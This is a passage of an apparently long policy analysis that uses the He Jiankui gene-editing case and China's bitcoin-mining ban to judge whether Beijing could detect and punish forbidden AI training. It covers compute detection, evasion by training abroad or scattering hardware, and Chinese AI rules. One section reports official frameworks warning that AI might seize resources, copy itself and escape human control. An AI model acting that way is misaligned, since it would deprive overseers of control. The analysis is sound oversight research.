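A single conviction raises our estimate of the probability that the state will punish the next exposed violator only from a half to two thirds. The second line equals 5% when x is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22, so there is still a 5% chance that the state punishes fewer than about 22% of exposed violators.

The court convicted three people, but their convictions count as one data point because they came from the same scandal. The authorities fired researchers in November 2026 after a child died in a gene-editing trial. If losing a job is punishment enough, that might count as a second success, which would raise the average to three quarters and the 5% point to 37%. Raising the 5% point above 80% would take 13 successes and no failures.

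Most people who follow China would have expected it to punish He Jiankui, who had no official backing, once the case had drawn worldwide attention, so his conviction should have surprised them very little. We would have learned far more if Beijing had let him off. By Levy's reasoning this was an easy case, and success in an easy case is weak evidence about harder ones, such as a company the state has invested in.

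### Multiplying the three steps

Suppose that in medicine the state finds 30% of violations in time, acts on 95% of those, and successfully enforces its orders in 90% of the cases where it acts. AI projects are bigger, so suppose it finds 60% of AI violations in time. Suppose also that it acts on only half of those, because it needs some of the companies involved, and that it enforces its orders as often as in medicine.

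Medicine: 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.26

AI: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27

Applying medicine's overall success rate to AI would give almost exactly the right answer, but only by luck, because enforcement is weakest at discovery in medicine and at willingness to act in AI. Applying the rate for a single step can produce a larger error. If medicine's 95% for willingness to act replaced the 50% for AI, the estimate for AI would be 51%, nearly twice what it should be.

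The 50% may itself be an average of very different cases. Suppose half the violations come from small teams and half from favoured firms, and the state acts on 95% of the small teams' violations it finds but only 5% of the favoured firms'. If it finds both equally often, it stops 51% of the small teams' violations and less than 3% of the favoured firms', so the overall figure of 27% is far from the rate for either group.

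### What one case can show about causes

A defender of the comparison can fairly object that this arithmetic treats He Jiankui's case as a single data point, when we also know something about how it unfolded. One case is sometimes enough if we understand why it turned out as it did.

Bennett compares two extremes. In one, a hypothetical voter backs a candidate whom every theory of voting predicts they would oppose, and explains that the candidate is their sister-in-law. This explanation is convincing but applies to hardly anyone else. In the other, Darwin studied several species of birds and arrived at a theory that should apply to all living things, because they all reproduce, vary and face selection by their environment. In each case, we can judge from the explanation how widely the lesson applies.

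Bennett also gives a medical example. In 2012 doctors treated a girl with leukaemia, Emily Whitehead, by altering her immune cells to attack the cancer, and within days she was close to death. They found that one inflammatory protein in her blood was at 1,000 times its normal level, gave her a drug that blocks it, and she quickly recovered. One recovery is not enough for a statistical conclusion, but the doctors could see what was killing her, which was useful for treating other patients.

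This way of reasoning also avoids part of the selection problem. Levy reports that many case-study specialists see no harm in choosing a case by its outcome if the aim is to trace causes within that case, since this requires no comparison with others. Tracing causes within one case still can't show how common the outcome is.

The He Jiankui case is informative about AI in this way only if the same causes operate in AI. The same officials, or at least officials who answer to the same leaders, would have to make the decisions. Whatever moved them to act against He would have to arise when an AI developer breaks the rules, and they would need to have no stronger reason to hold back. The state would also need similar leverage over the offender, for example through an employer, a licence or a passport. For the case to be informative about discovery, people who know about a forbidden project would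 need similar reasons to report it or say nothing.

The leaders' motive is the hardest of these to establish. If they acted to keep control, the He Jiankui case is some evidence of how they would treat AI developers. If they acted because of the outrage abroad, it is weaker evidence. The court heard the case in private, so outsiders have to infer the motive from what the state did in public.

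## Whether forbidden work would be found in time

He Jiankui's project needed ethics approval, volunteers, a fertility clinic and a maternity ward, and he eventually entered it in a public registry of clinical trials. The authorities could have noticed it at any of these points, but as far as the public record shows, they did not. The world learned of it from a journalist about a month after the twins' birth. A large AI training run needs chips, a building, a lot of electricity and a large staff. That should make it easier to detect than a secret pregnancy, if the people who see it can tell forbidden work from permitted work and have some reason to report it.

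### Where the authorities could have noticed He Jiankui

The fullest timeline comes from Cohen's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (2019), an investigation for the journal Science. On 7 March 2017 He Jiankui submitted an ethics application to a women's and children's hospital in Shenzhen. It openly described his plan to edit human embryos to produce babies resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera. The form carries seven signatures from the hospital's ethics committee, whose chairman had once been a director of He Jiankui's DNA sequencing company. The hospital later said it suspected forgery and that the committee had never met about the project. The city's medical ethics authorities said they had never received an application, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Gene-Editing Scientist He Jiankui Jailed for 3 Years* (2019).

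Cohen pointed out that the investigators had published no proof of the forgery. The court that convicted He Jiankui at the end of 2019 found that his team had fabricated the certificate, though it heard the evidence in private. Whoever signed the certificate, He Jiankui apparently used it for 20 months without anyone outside the hospital checking it.

Recruitment began in the same month, through a Beijing group that supports people with HIV. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Making sense of it all* that the consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine research. A volunteer who showed the form to a friend or a doctor would therefore not necessarily have alarmed them. On 10 June 2017 two couples discussed the form with He Jiankui in a conference room at his university, and two visiting scientists sat in. One of them, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Cohen that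 he was chatting about something else and had not known of any plan to implant edited embryos.

The fertility clinic had the most expert staff, but they may have seen the fewest signs of the embryo editing. Xinhua's account of the verdict, quoted by Sixth Tone, refers to "unwitting doctors" who transferred the embryos. In MIT Technology Review's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019), the fertility specialist Jeanne O'Brien explained that in vitro fertilisation follows the same steps and timetable whether or not someone edits the embryo. He Jiankui would have needed only one willing embryologist to inject the CRISPR components at the time of insemination. The doctors may not have known that the father had HIV, because other men had taken the blood tests.

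The twins were born in October 2018 after an embryo transfer in late March or early April, according to a book excerpt by the law professor Henry Greely, published by Stanford Law School. A pregnancy from an edited embryo looks like any other, so an obstetrician would have had no reason to call the authorities. He Jiankui registered the trial with the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry only on 8 November, after the birth. Greely suspects that he did so to improve his chances of publishing.

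To prevent the twins' birth, the state would have had to find the project before the embryo transfer, about a year after the ethics application. The one public clue in that year was a talk He Jiankui gave at an American conference in the summer of 2017. He described his animal experiments and tests on more than 300 human embryos, and the talk was on YouTube, as MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) reported. He did not mention that he was already recruiting couples, but the research was itself a warning sign. Although the talk was public, Chinese bioethicists writing in Issues in Science and Technology complain that he never published the animal experiments, and say they would otherwise have known to keep an eye on him.

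### Who knew, and who made it public

He Jiankui hid the project from regulators but told many other people. His publicist, Ryan Ferrell, gave Cohen a list of about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing before the news broke. They included the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, business executives and at least one Chinese politician. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, spent more than half an hour telling He Jiankui why the idea was wrong, and assumed he had talked him out of it. Mello objected to the experiment and asked not to be kept informed. Nobody on the list is known to have alerted a Chinese regulator.

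The Associated Press had been talking to He Jiankui's team for at least seven weeks, by Greely's account. The journal Nature was reviewing his manuscript, and its editors dropped it the day the story came out, according to MIT Technology Review. He Jiankui and Ferrell had planned to announce the births alongside a published paper, a month or two after a scientific summit in Hong Kong.

Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review found the registry documents and published the first report on the evening of Sunday, 25 November 2018, in the United States, which was Monday morning in China. The Associated Press then released its own story, and He Jiankui posted his videos. Regalado therefore probably brought the news forward by a few weeks, using documents that He Jiankui himself had put online.

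These dates fit the official findings. Provincial investigators dated the experiments from March 2017, the month of the ethics application, to November 2018, when the story broke. The only conflicting date is in He Jiankui's manuscript, which puts the birth in November instead of October, perhaps to make the family harder to identify.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Cohen that the Chinese government must have been "totally aware" of the work at every step, because China has the best surveillance system in the world and He Jiankui wasn't especially secretive. Some evidence suggests that officials knew something. In a text message that Cohen obtained, He Jiankui wrote that he had discussed the timing of the announcement with a "Mayor Xie". Two people close to the scientist identified Xie as a deputy mayor of Nanshan, the Shenzhen district whose court later convicted He Jiankui. The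 official did not answer Cohen's questions.

Still, Church infers what the government knew from what it could have found out. A state can read many messages without looking for mentions of edited embryos. The bioethicists in Issues in Science and Technology describe research regulators as shocked. Chen and colleagues add that the People's Daily website quickly deleted its celebration of the births as criticism spread, which would be odd if the leadership had been following the project for a year and a half.

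It seems more likely that a few local officials knew part of the story and that the national regulators did not. That would fit Drexel and Kelley's expectation that bad news reaches Chinese leaders late. But a local official who thought a Chinese scientist was about to achieve a world first wouldn't have considered it bad news. Officials in a city hoping for the next DeepSeek might make the same mistake about an AI project.

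### What a large training run leaves behind

One argument that forbidden AI work would be found early is that it needs large equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier training depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", so regulators could concentrate on the world's five to ten largest companies. He also finds that the AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the supply chain for nuclear materials. Each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

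Take a cluster of 20,000 chips of the H100 class. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double each chip's 700 watts, so 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable assumption:

20,000 × 1.4 kW = 28,000 kW = 28 MW

Several governments have used 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as the size at which a training run deserves extra scrutiny. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. The cluster would then reach the threshold in:

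10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

Over that time it would use about 97,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. Before the run starts, someone has to sell the developer the chips, put up or rent out the building and agree to supply the power. These people would know about the project months before there was a finished model. (A developer who gets American chips around the export controls will hide the purchase from Washington, and that may make it harder for Beijing to trace as well.)

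The staff are another possible source. He Jiankui's 60 or so confidants stayed silent, as far as anyone knows, and this gives a rough idea of how often insiders report. Suppose each of them had the same independent chance *r* of telling the authorities. Then:

P(all 60 stay silent) = (1 − r)⁶⁰

If *r* were 5%, the chance of no reports would have been only about 5%, so *r* was probably lower. If *r* were 1%, no reports would have been slightly more likely than not. At the same 1%, a laboratory with 300 employees would have a 95% chance of producing at least one report (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

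That is probably too optimistic, because colleagues do not decide independently. They work for the same company, own shares in it, and may all believe that the government secretly approves. But many of the people He Jiankui confided in lived in America and had no obvious Chinese office to call, whereas an engineer in Hangzhou would know how to reach the police. A large staff makes a report more likely only if some of them think the work is wrong or fear punishment for keeping quiet.

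The bigger problem is that inspectors could see a training run without knowing whether it is forbidden. O'Brien's point about fertility clinics applies here. A cluster training a prohibited model uses the same chips and electricity as one training a permitted model, and companies such as Alibaba train models all the time. A limit on size would be the easiest to check, because inspectors could count chips and days. To check a ban on a particular capability or training method, they would have to look at what the chips were doing.

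Belfield proposes that companies notify the government before a large computing run and let auditors see how they use their data centres. In one method he describes, auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run, although the auditor still doesn't learn what it is computing. He adds that until recently governments usually learned of new frontier models from the companies' announcements, much as they learned of the edited babies from an announcement.

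### The ban on bitcoin mining

China has already tried to shut down an industry that depends on chips, buildings and electricity: it banned Bitcoin mining in 2021. Miners run specialised machines that make trillions of guesses per second at a number, and whoever finds it first may add the next batch of transactions to the currency's public ledger and collect new coins. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, cited financial stability and energy use as reasons for the ban, according to Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban*, which summarises a Reuters report.

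China's ban on bitcoin mining seemed to work at once, but for only two months. *Bitcoin mining* (2022), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, puts China's share of the world's mining at practically zero in July and August 2021, 22% in September and 21% in January 2022. By January, China had about 40 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses).

The industry has since grown. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share at 14.1% in the last quarter of 2025, third after the United States and Russia. The share is lower than in 2022, but the whole network had grown so much that it amounted to about 145 exahashes per second. If the machines use about 20 joules per terahash (a trillion guesses), which is typical of fairly modern ones, the power they need is:

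145,000,000 TH/s × 20 J/TH = 2.9 billion watts, or 2.9 GW

2.9 GW ÷ 28 MW ≈ 104

More than four years after the ban, illegal mining in China was using about as much electricity as a hundred of the 20,000-chip clusters. The estimate ranges from about 80 to 155 clusters if the mining machines use between 15 and 30 joules per terahash. This is evidence against the view that Beijing could not overlook a data centre because of its electricity use.

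One explanation is that the figures are wrong. Mining pools, which combine the work of many miners, report where their members appear to be, but miners can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN). The Cambridge researchers acknowledge this. Their data place 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, though they know of no significant mines in either country. They also doubt that anyone could have built hidden sites in China fast enough to explain the jump in September 2021. They think it more likely that many Chinese miners kept mining through the summer over foreign connections. As these miners grew more confident, they would have returned to local connections, which are faster and therefore more profitable.

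If that is right, the error made the ban look more effective than it was. But error cannot explain all of the apparent effect. The computing power of the whole bitcoin network, which doesn't depend on where miners say they are, fell to 57 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021, less than a third of its level before the ban. Within weeks, the state had shut down a very large number of machines or driven them abroad.

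The later estimates draw on more than internet addresses. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) says the company combines pool data with sales of machines and the software they run. Blockhead reports that the manufacturer Canaan earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. Some buyers may have shipped their machines elsewhere, but such a rise would be strange in a country with no mining. China's exact share of mining is uncertain, and another firm's estimate in the same report is 15% to 20%. Still, it is hard to believe the estimates are so far off that the mining uses only as much electricity as a few clusters.

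A better objection is that miners can scatter their machines. A modern machine makes perhaps 200 trillion guesses per second and draws 4 kilowatts, so 145 exahashes per second would take about 725,000 of them. Each works on its own and needs only a slow internet connection. The Cambridge researchers say miners hide mainly by using small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* reports that people in the trade repeatedly name Xinjiang, which covers about a sixth of China and has plenty of energy and empty land.

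Training is much harder to spread across sites because the chips have to keep exchanging results. In the simplest method, every chip adjusts its own copy of the model after each small batch of data, and the chips then combine their changes so that the copies stay identical. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, requires sending about two terabytes per exchange. That takes 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection between two sites, but seconds inside a good data centre. In a run that needs many thousands of exchanges, the transfers alone would take months. Methods that let each site work alone for hundreds of steps reduce the problem, and Belfield concedes that advances in distributed training would weaken his case. For now, a developer who wants to train a frontier model has good reason to keep the chips together, where they are easier to find.

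Local officials may also have economic reasons to tolerate cryptocurrency mining. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that mining uses energy the region can't send elsewhere, and that new projects were under construction. Miners also use spare capacity in data centres that investors overbuilt. Patrick Gruhn, who runs the company Perpetuals.com, sees the revival as a sign that regional economic interests are making policy more flexible. The NDRC did not comment. TheEnergyMag mentions unconfirmed, anonymous posts about police raids that seized hundreds of thousands of machines in Xinjiang.

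If officials know about the mines and leave them alone, the state has found the violations but failed at the next step, deciding to act. Beijing almost certainly knows that mining continues, because estimates of it are published. It may not know where the mines are, but if it badly wanted to locate 2.9 gigawatts of mining, it could start with the companies that sell the power and the machines. The authorities probably stopped looking very hard after 2021. This is a problem for anyone who relies on local governments to report AI projects, because a city with a half-empty data centre has as much reason to welcome a paying customer as Xinjiang has to welcome a miner.

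Cryptocurrency mining was easier to police than AI would be in one respect, because all of it was illegal and an inspector who found a room full of mining machines needed no further evidence. But Beijing might search harder for AI it considered dangerous than for miners who waste electricity.

A future decline in Chinese mining would not necessarily show that enforcement had improved. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) attributes recent changes in mining worldwide to an economic downturn and to investors moving money into AI.

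### What the state knows about its computing power

The Chinese government keeps count of the country's computing power. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* reports that the industry ministry put domestic AI computing power at 1,882 exaflops, or 1,882 billion billion operations per second. That is more than 6,000 times what appears for China in the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. Most of the gap exists because the ministry counts the simpler arithmetic that AI uses and because Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their best machines to the ranking. By the ranking's stricter standard, the ministry's figure would be about 120 to 230 exaflops. The computing power that the headline calls "dark" is hidden from foreigners, and the gap doesn't show that Beijing has lost track of any of it.

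However, a national total is not much use for finding a violation. If the ministry counts operations at the precision usual in AI, the 20,000-chip cluster would add about 20 exaflops, or roughly 1% of the total. An error of that size could easily go unnoticed in a sum added up from many companies and provinces. The total also measures only the machines' capacity, and a regulator needs to know who is using them and for how long.

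The government's plans could change this. The industry ministry is building a nationwide computing grid that connects national, local and smaller centres, according to The Star. A separate plan under discussion, led by the NDRC, would link computing facilities into one network run by China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Quartz. These state-owned operators would then hold the customer records for a large part of the country's AI computing, and could see who had rented 20,000 chips for five months.

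The ministry wants the network to make computing power cheap and widely available, especially to small businesses, not to detect training runs. The network would make a giant training run easier to spot, but it would also let a small team rent a few servers more cheaply, among far more customers doing the same.

### Training abroad and small teams

None of this covers computers in other countries. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models partly in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechSpot. They lease data centres from foreign operators, who keep legal control of the hardware. A Chinese ministry can't send inspectors there, and the local power company has no duty to tell Beijing about a new customer. DeepSeek, by contrast, stockpiled Nvidia chips before the latest export bans and trains its models in China, where a team of Huawei engineers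 works at its headquarters.

Training a model abroad hides the machines from Beijing, but the project is harder to hide, because the company still has its head office and most of its engineers in China and has to send money abroad to pay for the lease. Beijing could ask Alibaba what it was training in Malaysia. Whether Alibaba answered honestly would depend on how much it feared the consequences of lying, and officials would have no electricity meter to check the answer against. The American licensing rule of November 2026 may bring some of this work back to China, where officials could check electricity use.

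Small teams that modify open-weight models are harder to find. The table shows estimates of how long their work would take, based on the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. The estimates are for a model with a trillion parameters. They use 100 million tokens for a light modification and 10 billion for a full retraining, which are guesses at what a team might use. The last column gives the chance that inspectors would arrive during the work if they visited every data centre once every six months without warning.

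| Project | Chips | Power | Duration | Chance that a visit falls during it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light modification | 24 | 34 kW | 17 hours | 0.4% |
| Full retraining of a published model | 200 | 280 kW | 9 days | 5% |
| Frontier training run (10²⁶ operations) | 20,000 | 28 MW | 145 days | 80% |

Even these small percentages assume inspectors would recognise forbidden work when they saw it. The rule also overstates the time for the many large models that use only some of their parameters for each token. A full retraining draws as much power as 70 bitcoin mining machines, and Chinese miners are running about 700,000 of those machines if the mining estimates are right.

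The He Jiankui case is a fair guide to whether the state would find a small AI team's forbidden work in time, though if anything it overstates the state's chances. He Jiankui needed a year, eight couples and a fertility clinic, while three engineers could finish in a weekend without telling anyone. The state might still hear of them from the company renting them cloud servers, if that company had to report suspicious customers. It might also hear from the engineers themselves, because people who want credit for their work tend to talk about it, as He Jiankui did.

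His case is a poor guide to a frontier run inside China, because the state would have months to find a project that dozens of suppliers and officials already knew about. A missed violation in medicine should therefore lower expectations of catching such a run much less than it did in the earlier calculation for a similar system. The bitcoin ban better illustrates the main risk there, which is that officials would ignore violations.

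### The cost of finding out late

Because He Jiankui's gene editing was discovered late, three children were left with altered genes. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019) quotes Zhou Qi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as saying that if the edited genes entered the human gene pool, "the impact will be irreversible". If the edits are also in the egg cells of the twins, Lulu and Nana, all of Nana's children would inherit an altered copy of the CCR5 gene, because both of her copies are altered, and each of Lulu's children would have a 50% chance of inheriting one. Nobody can be sure whether the egg cells carry the edits. The data in He's manuscript suggest that different cells carry different edits, and he could test only a few cells from each embryo, so he may have missed other unwanted changes.

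The harm is serious for the children and hard to undo, but it spreads slowly because a generation takes a couple of decades. Doctors know who the three children are, and the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019) says that officials and experts would follow their health. Late discovery still helped. The third child's mother was already pregnant when the news broke, but the ministry's order prevented further embryo transfers, and He Jiankui's talks with a New York fertility doctor about opening a clinic in China came to nothing.

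The harm from discovering a forbidden AI model late depends on whether anyone outside the company has a copy. If the model is still on the developer's own servers, the authorities can order the company to delete it, even months after training finished. That would prevent most of the harm, unless someone had already stolen the model or it had done damage inside the company. Medicine has no equivalent remedy once a child has been born.

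Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, people in other countries can download them within hours. Beijing can remove the files from Chinese websites and arrest the developer, but it cannot recall those copies. Each copy works as well as the original, and its owner can modify it or pass it on without a clinic, a pregnancy or a 20-year wait. Most published models have caused nothing like a catastrophe, so being unable to recall them may do little harm. But if a model gave many people a dangerous ability, stopping its maker would do much less good than stopping He Jiankui did, since he was the only person running his experiment.

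The state would probably learn of such a publication faster than it learned of the twins, because the developer would announce it. But this would be of little use, because officials could prevent the harm only if they knew what a laboratory was about to publish. They might not learn that from the release filing, which mainly covers services offered to the Chinese public. They would more likely hear it from someone on the staff.

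## Which acts the law forbids in medicine and in AI

Once officials have found a project, they need a rule that it breaks. Medicine now has a clear rule, which makes implanting a gene-edited embryo a crime. Most Chinese AI rules apply only when a company offers a service to the public, so a company that trains an enormous model and keeps it in-house may not have broken any. But He Jiankui went to prison even though the law on embryo editing had a similar gap in 2018.

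### The charge against He Jiankui and the crime that came later

Editing an embryo was not a crime at the time, and the ethics guidelines that He Jiankui broke carried no penalties, so prosecutors used Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which covers people who practise medicine without a doctor's licence in serious circumstances. They had to show that the three defendants had no licence, that their work on the couples counted as practising medicine, and that the case was serious.

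The basic form of this offence carries at most three years in prison, which is what He Jiankui got. Longer sentences require serious harm to a patient's health, or a death. Serious harm would have been hard to prove because the twins were apparently healthy and nobody knew how the altered gene would affect them.

The charge depended on who did the work, so prosecutors could not have used it if a licensed fertility doctor had edited and implanted the same embryos.

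Article 336-1, added in 2021, makes it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a human or an animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo in a human, if the circumstances are serious. The sentence is up to three years, or three to seven years if the circumstances are especially serious, with a fine in either case. A medical licence is no defence. The crime is complete at implantation, so police don't have to wait for a birth. The article doesn't cover editing an embryo in a laboratory without implanting it.

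*The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* (Li, 2026) still identifies three problems: the law changes more slowly than the techniques, the evidence is highly specialised, and several departments share oversight, which can leave gaps between them.

### What Order No. 818 requires

The criminal law punishes one act at the end of a long process, and the State Council's Order No. 818 regulates the steps before it. The order covers any new technique that works on human cells or molecules and has not yet been used clinically in China. It expressly includes work on eggs, sperm and embryos that someone later implants.

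A study's sponsor must be a legal entity established in China, and the hospital that carries it out must be in the top grade of the Chinese system. The lead researcher must be a licensed doctor with a senior title who practises mainly at that hospital. He Jiankui, a university scientist trained in physics, could not have led such a study. Laboratory and animal work must first show that the technique is safe and effective. The hospital's academic and ethics committees then review the plan. Within five working days of their approval, the hospital must file the plan with the national health authorities, along with the committees' opinions, the consent form and proof of where the money comes from.

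The health authorities publish the filing and have experts evaluate it. They can suspend a study that carries risks and must end one that carries major risks. Inspectors may enter the premises, copy records and seize equipment.

The penalties depend on the violation:

| Violation | Fine | Ban on such research | Responsible managers and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that is forbidden outright | 1–10 million yuan | 5 years | 100,000–200,000 yuan and a ban of 10 years to life |
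| No ethics or academic review, or no earlier proof of safety | 500,000–5 million yuan | 3 years | 20,000–100,000 yuan and a 5-year ban |
| Unqualified hospital or sponsor, or failure to file after a warning | 200,000–1 million yuan | 2 years | 10,000–50,000 yuan and a 3-year ban |

An offender who made at least 1 million yuan from a violation instead pays 10 to 20 times the gains for the first kind and 5 to 10 times for the second. The heaviest fine for a hospital that broke the assisted reproduction rules in 2018 was 30,000 yuan.

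### Whether privately funded research still escapes

Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, argued in Times Higher Education's *China ‘must close gene editing loopholes’* (2023) that China's reforms had missed an important group, because research funded by industry, philanthropists or crowdfunding fell outside the regulators' oversight. "There's no provision on what they can or can't do at the moment," the magazine quoted her as saying, and nobody could tell her who was supposed to oversee such genome editing. The newest medical ethics rules at the time were addressed to hospitals, universities and research institutes. He Jiankui, by then out of prison, was looking for private investors and patients for a gene therapy against Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.

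Order No. 818 resolves most of this. Its research bans apply to any organisation or individual, whoever is paying. The accompanying English translation limits the main penalties to medical institutions, but the Chinese original does not. Gu, Zheng and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, point out that sponsors no longer have to be medical institutions, so a biotech company can start a study openly and comes under the same rules as a university. The National Health Commission is now in charge, which settles the question Joy Zhang raised about who is.

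Privately funded work still gets less scrutiny in one respect. The departments that supervise universities and research institutes must report violations to the health authorities. A private company often has no such parent department, so no official has a standing duty to monitor it. The main check is the company's hospital partner, and He Jiankui's experience with hospitals shows that this check depends heavily on the hospital.

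The order is also less strict than its 2019 draft. Gu and colleagues note that the draft would have required official approval before a study began, whereas the final version requires only a filing. Research can start once the hospital's own committees have agreed, without waiting for a reply from Beijing. A researcher who forged an ethics approval and never filed anything would be breaking several rules, but the authorities would not learn about him through any of them.

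Regulators are also still trying to stop institutions from exploiting loopholes to profit from experimental treatments. In April 2026 the National Health Commission published draft rules to close those loopholes, which some institutions had used, according to Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026). So Joy Zhang's objection was right when she made it, but it now applies mainly to who would notice a violation, and much less to what the law covers.

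### AI rules that start when a service opens

China's main rules on generative AI, issued by the CAC and other departments in 2023, regulate a different kind of act: companies offering AI-generated text, images and other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Regulators added this explicit exemption when they revised the April 2023 draft, so they seem to have excluded unreleased work deliberately.

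The measures require a release filing before launch for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that a provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights. A 2025 national standard lists 31 categories of risk to test for. In practice, a company gives its provincial cyberspace office its test questions, the results of its own tests and a list of blocked keywords. Officials try the model themselves and send the case to the CAC in Beijing.

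A large laboratory has to file before it opens a chatbot to the public, which may be months after it trained the model. A start-up that builds its product on another company's approved model usually needs only a simpler registration with local officials. Three engineers who modify a published model for their own use don't need to file anything. It is less clear what the law would require if they posted the modified parameters online, because a download is not obviously a service.

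If a company opens a service without filing, regulators can use the penalties in China's cybersecurity and data laws. If those laws don't cover the case, the measures let regulators warn the company, criticise it publicly and order it to fix the problem. They can also suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Suspension is a threat to a company with a popular chatbot, but not to one whose model has no outside users.

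The voluntary promises also centre on public release. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, pledged in December 2024 to assess safety before making models and services public. They describe one scheme that goes further, a voluntary 2025 risk framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI. It sets "red lines" for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone obtain a biological weapon, and crossing one can mean halting development as well as release.

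In October 2026 China introduced new export controls on AI. A headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described them as "not the end of open weight". Export controls may eventually limit what a company can publish abroad, but a model that stays on the company's own servers in China has not been exported.

### Official warnings about losing control

Chinese regulators have considered the dangers of advanced AI. In September 2024, a safety framework prepared under the CAC's guidance warned that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. A commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is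 preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, went further in the latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its preface says that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement will exceed their ability to predict and control it. The framework includes a section of safety guidance on developing models, not just using them, but it also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

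None of these frameworks is binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said this of the second version, though it thought the text could preview later standards and perhaps regulations. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), described the third version as a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, even though it is not compulsory. Such documents often do work this way in China, and companies probably take them seriously. But China's embryo research guidelines were also clear and official in 2018, and they had no penalties either.

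The CAC and other departments issued more specific guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. Under these guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, The Straits Times reports, and so apply to everyday products a concern that the frameworks treat as more distant. They cover how agents behave but do not limit how capable a model a company may train.

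An October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI that commits the state to supporting research, improving ethics rules and strengthening risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the addition as a sign of continued policy attention, but the clause gives developers no new duties.

A comprehensive law might. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, announced that China would speed up work on basic, comprehensive AI legislation. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). These standards would presumably cover training. The government does not appear to have published a draft since then. The drafts in circulation come from legal scholars, including groups at Zhejiang University and Nanjing University. Concordia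 AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* counts the Nanjing text as the third such draft.

The timing of an AI law is hard to predict. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed one, but no official draft followed. In medicine, He Jiankui's announcement caused a worldwide scandal, yet the new crime took effect 27 months later and Order No. 818 nearly seven and a half years later. The generative AI measures, by contrast, took effect less than nine months after the launch of ChatGPT. Chinese regulators can write rules quickly when they are worried about what the public will read, and a ministry can issue a measure far more easily than the legislature can pass a law.

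### The ethics review that covers both fields

One set of rules applies to both embryo editing and AI, and it dates partly from the He Jiankui affair. In July 2019, eight months after his announcement, China's leaders approved a plan for a national science and technology ethics committee. The committee has subcommittees for life sciences, medicine and AI, and since 2023 it has been an expert body under the Communist Party's science commission. It advises and helps coordinate policy but does not investigate or fine anyone.

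The 2023 ethics review measures, which appear in English in AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, make universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for reviewing their own research. Those working in sensitive areas of life science, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee. Outside experts must also carry out a second review of a short list of especially risky work. The list includes basic research that alters the genes of human embryos, the development of AI models that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes, and the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for use where safety or health is at risk.

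That list includes "development", and the exemption in the generative AI measures does not apply here, so a company may need an ethics review even for a model it never intends to offer to anyone.

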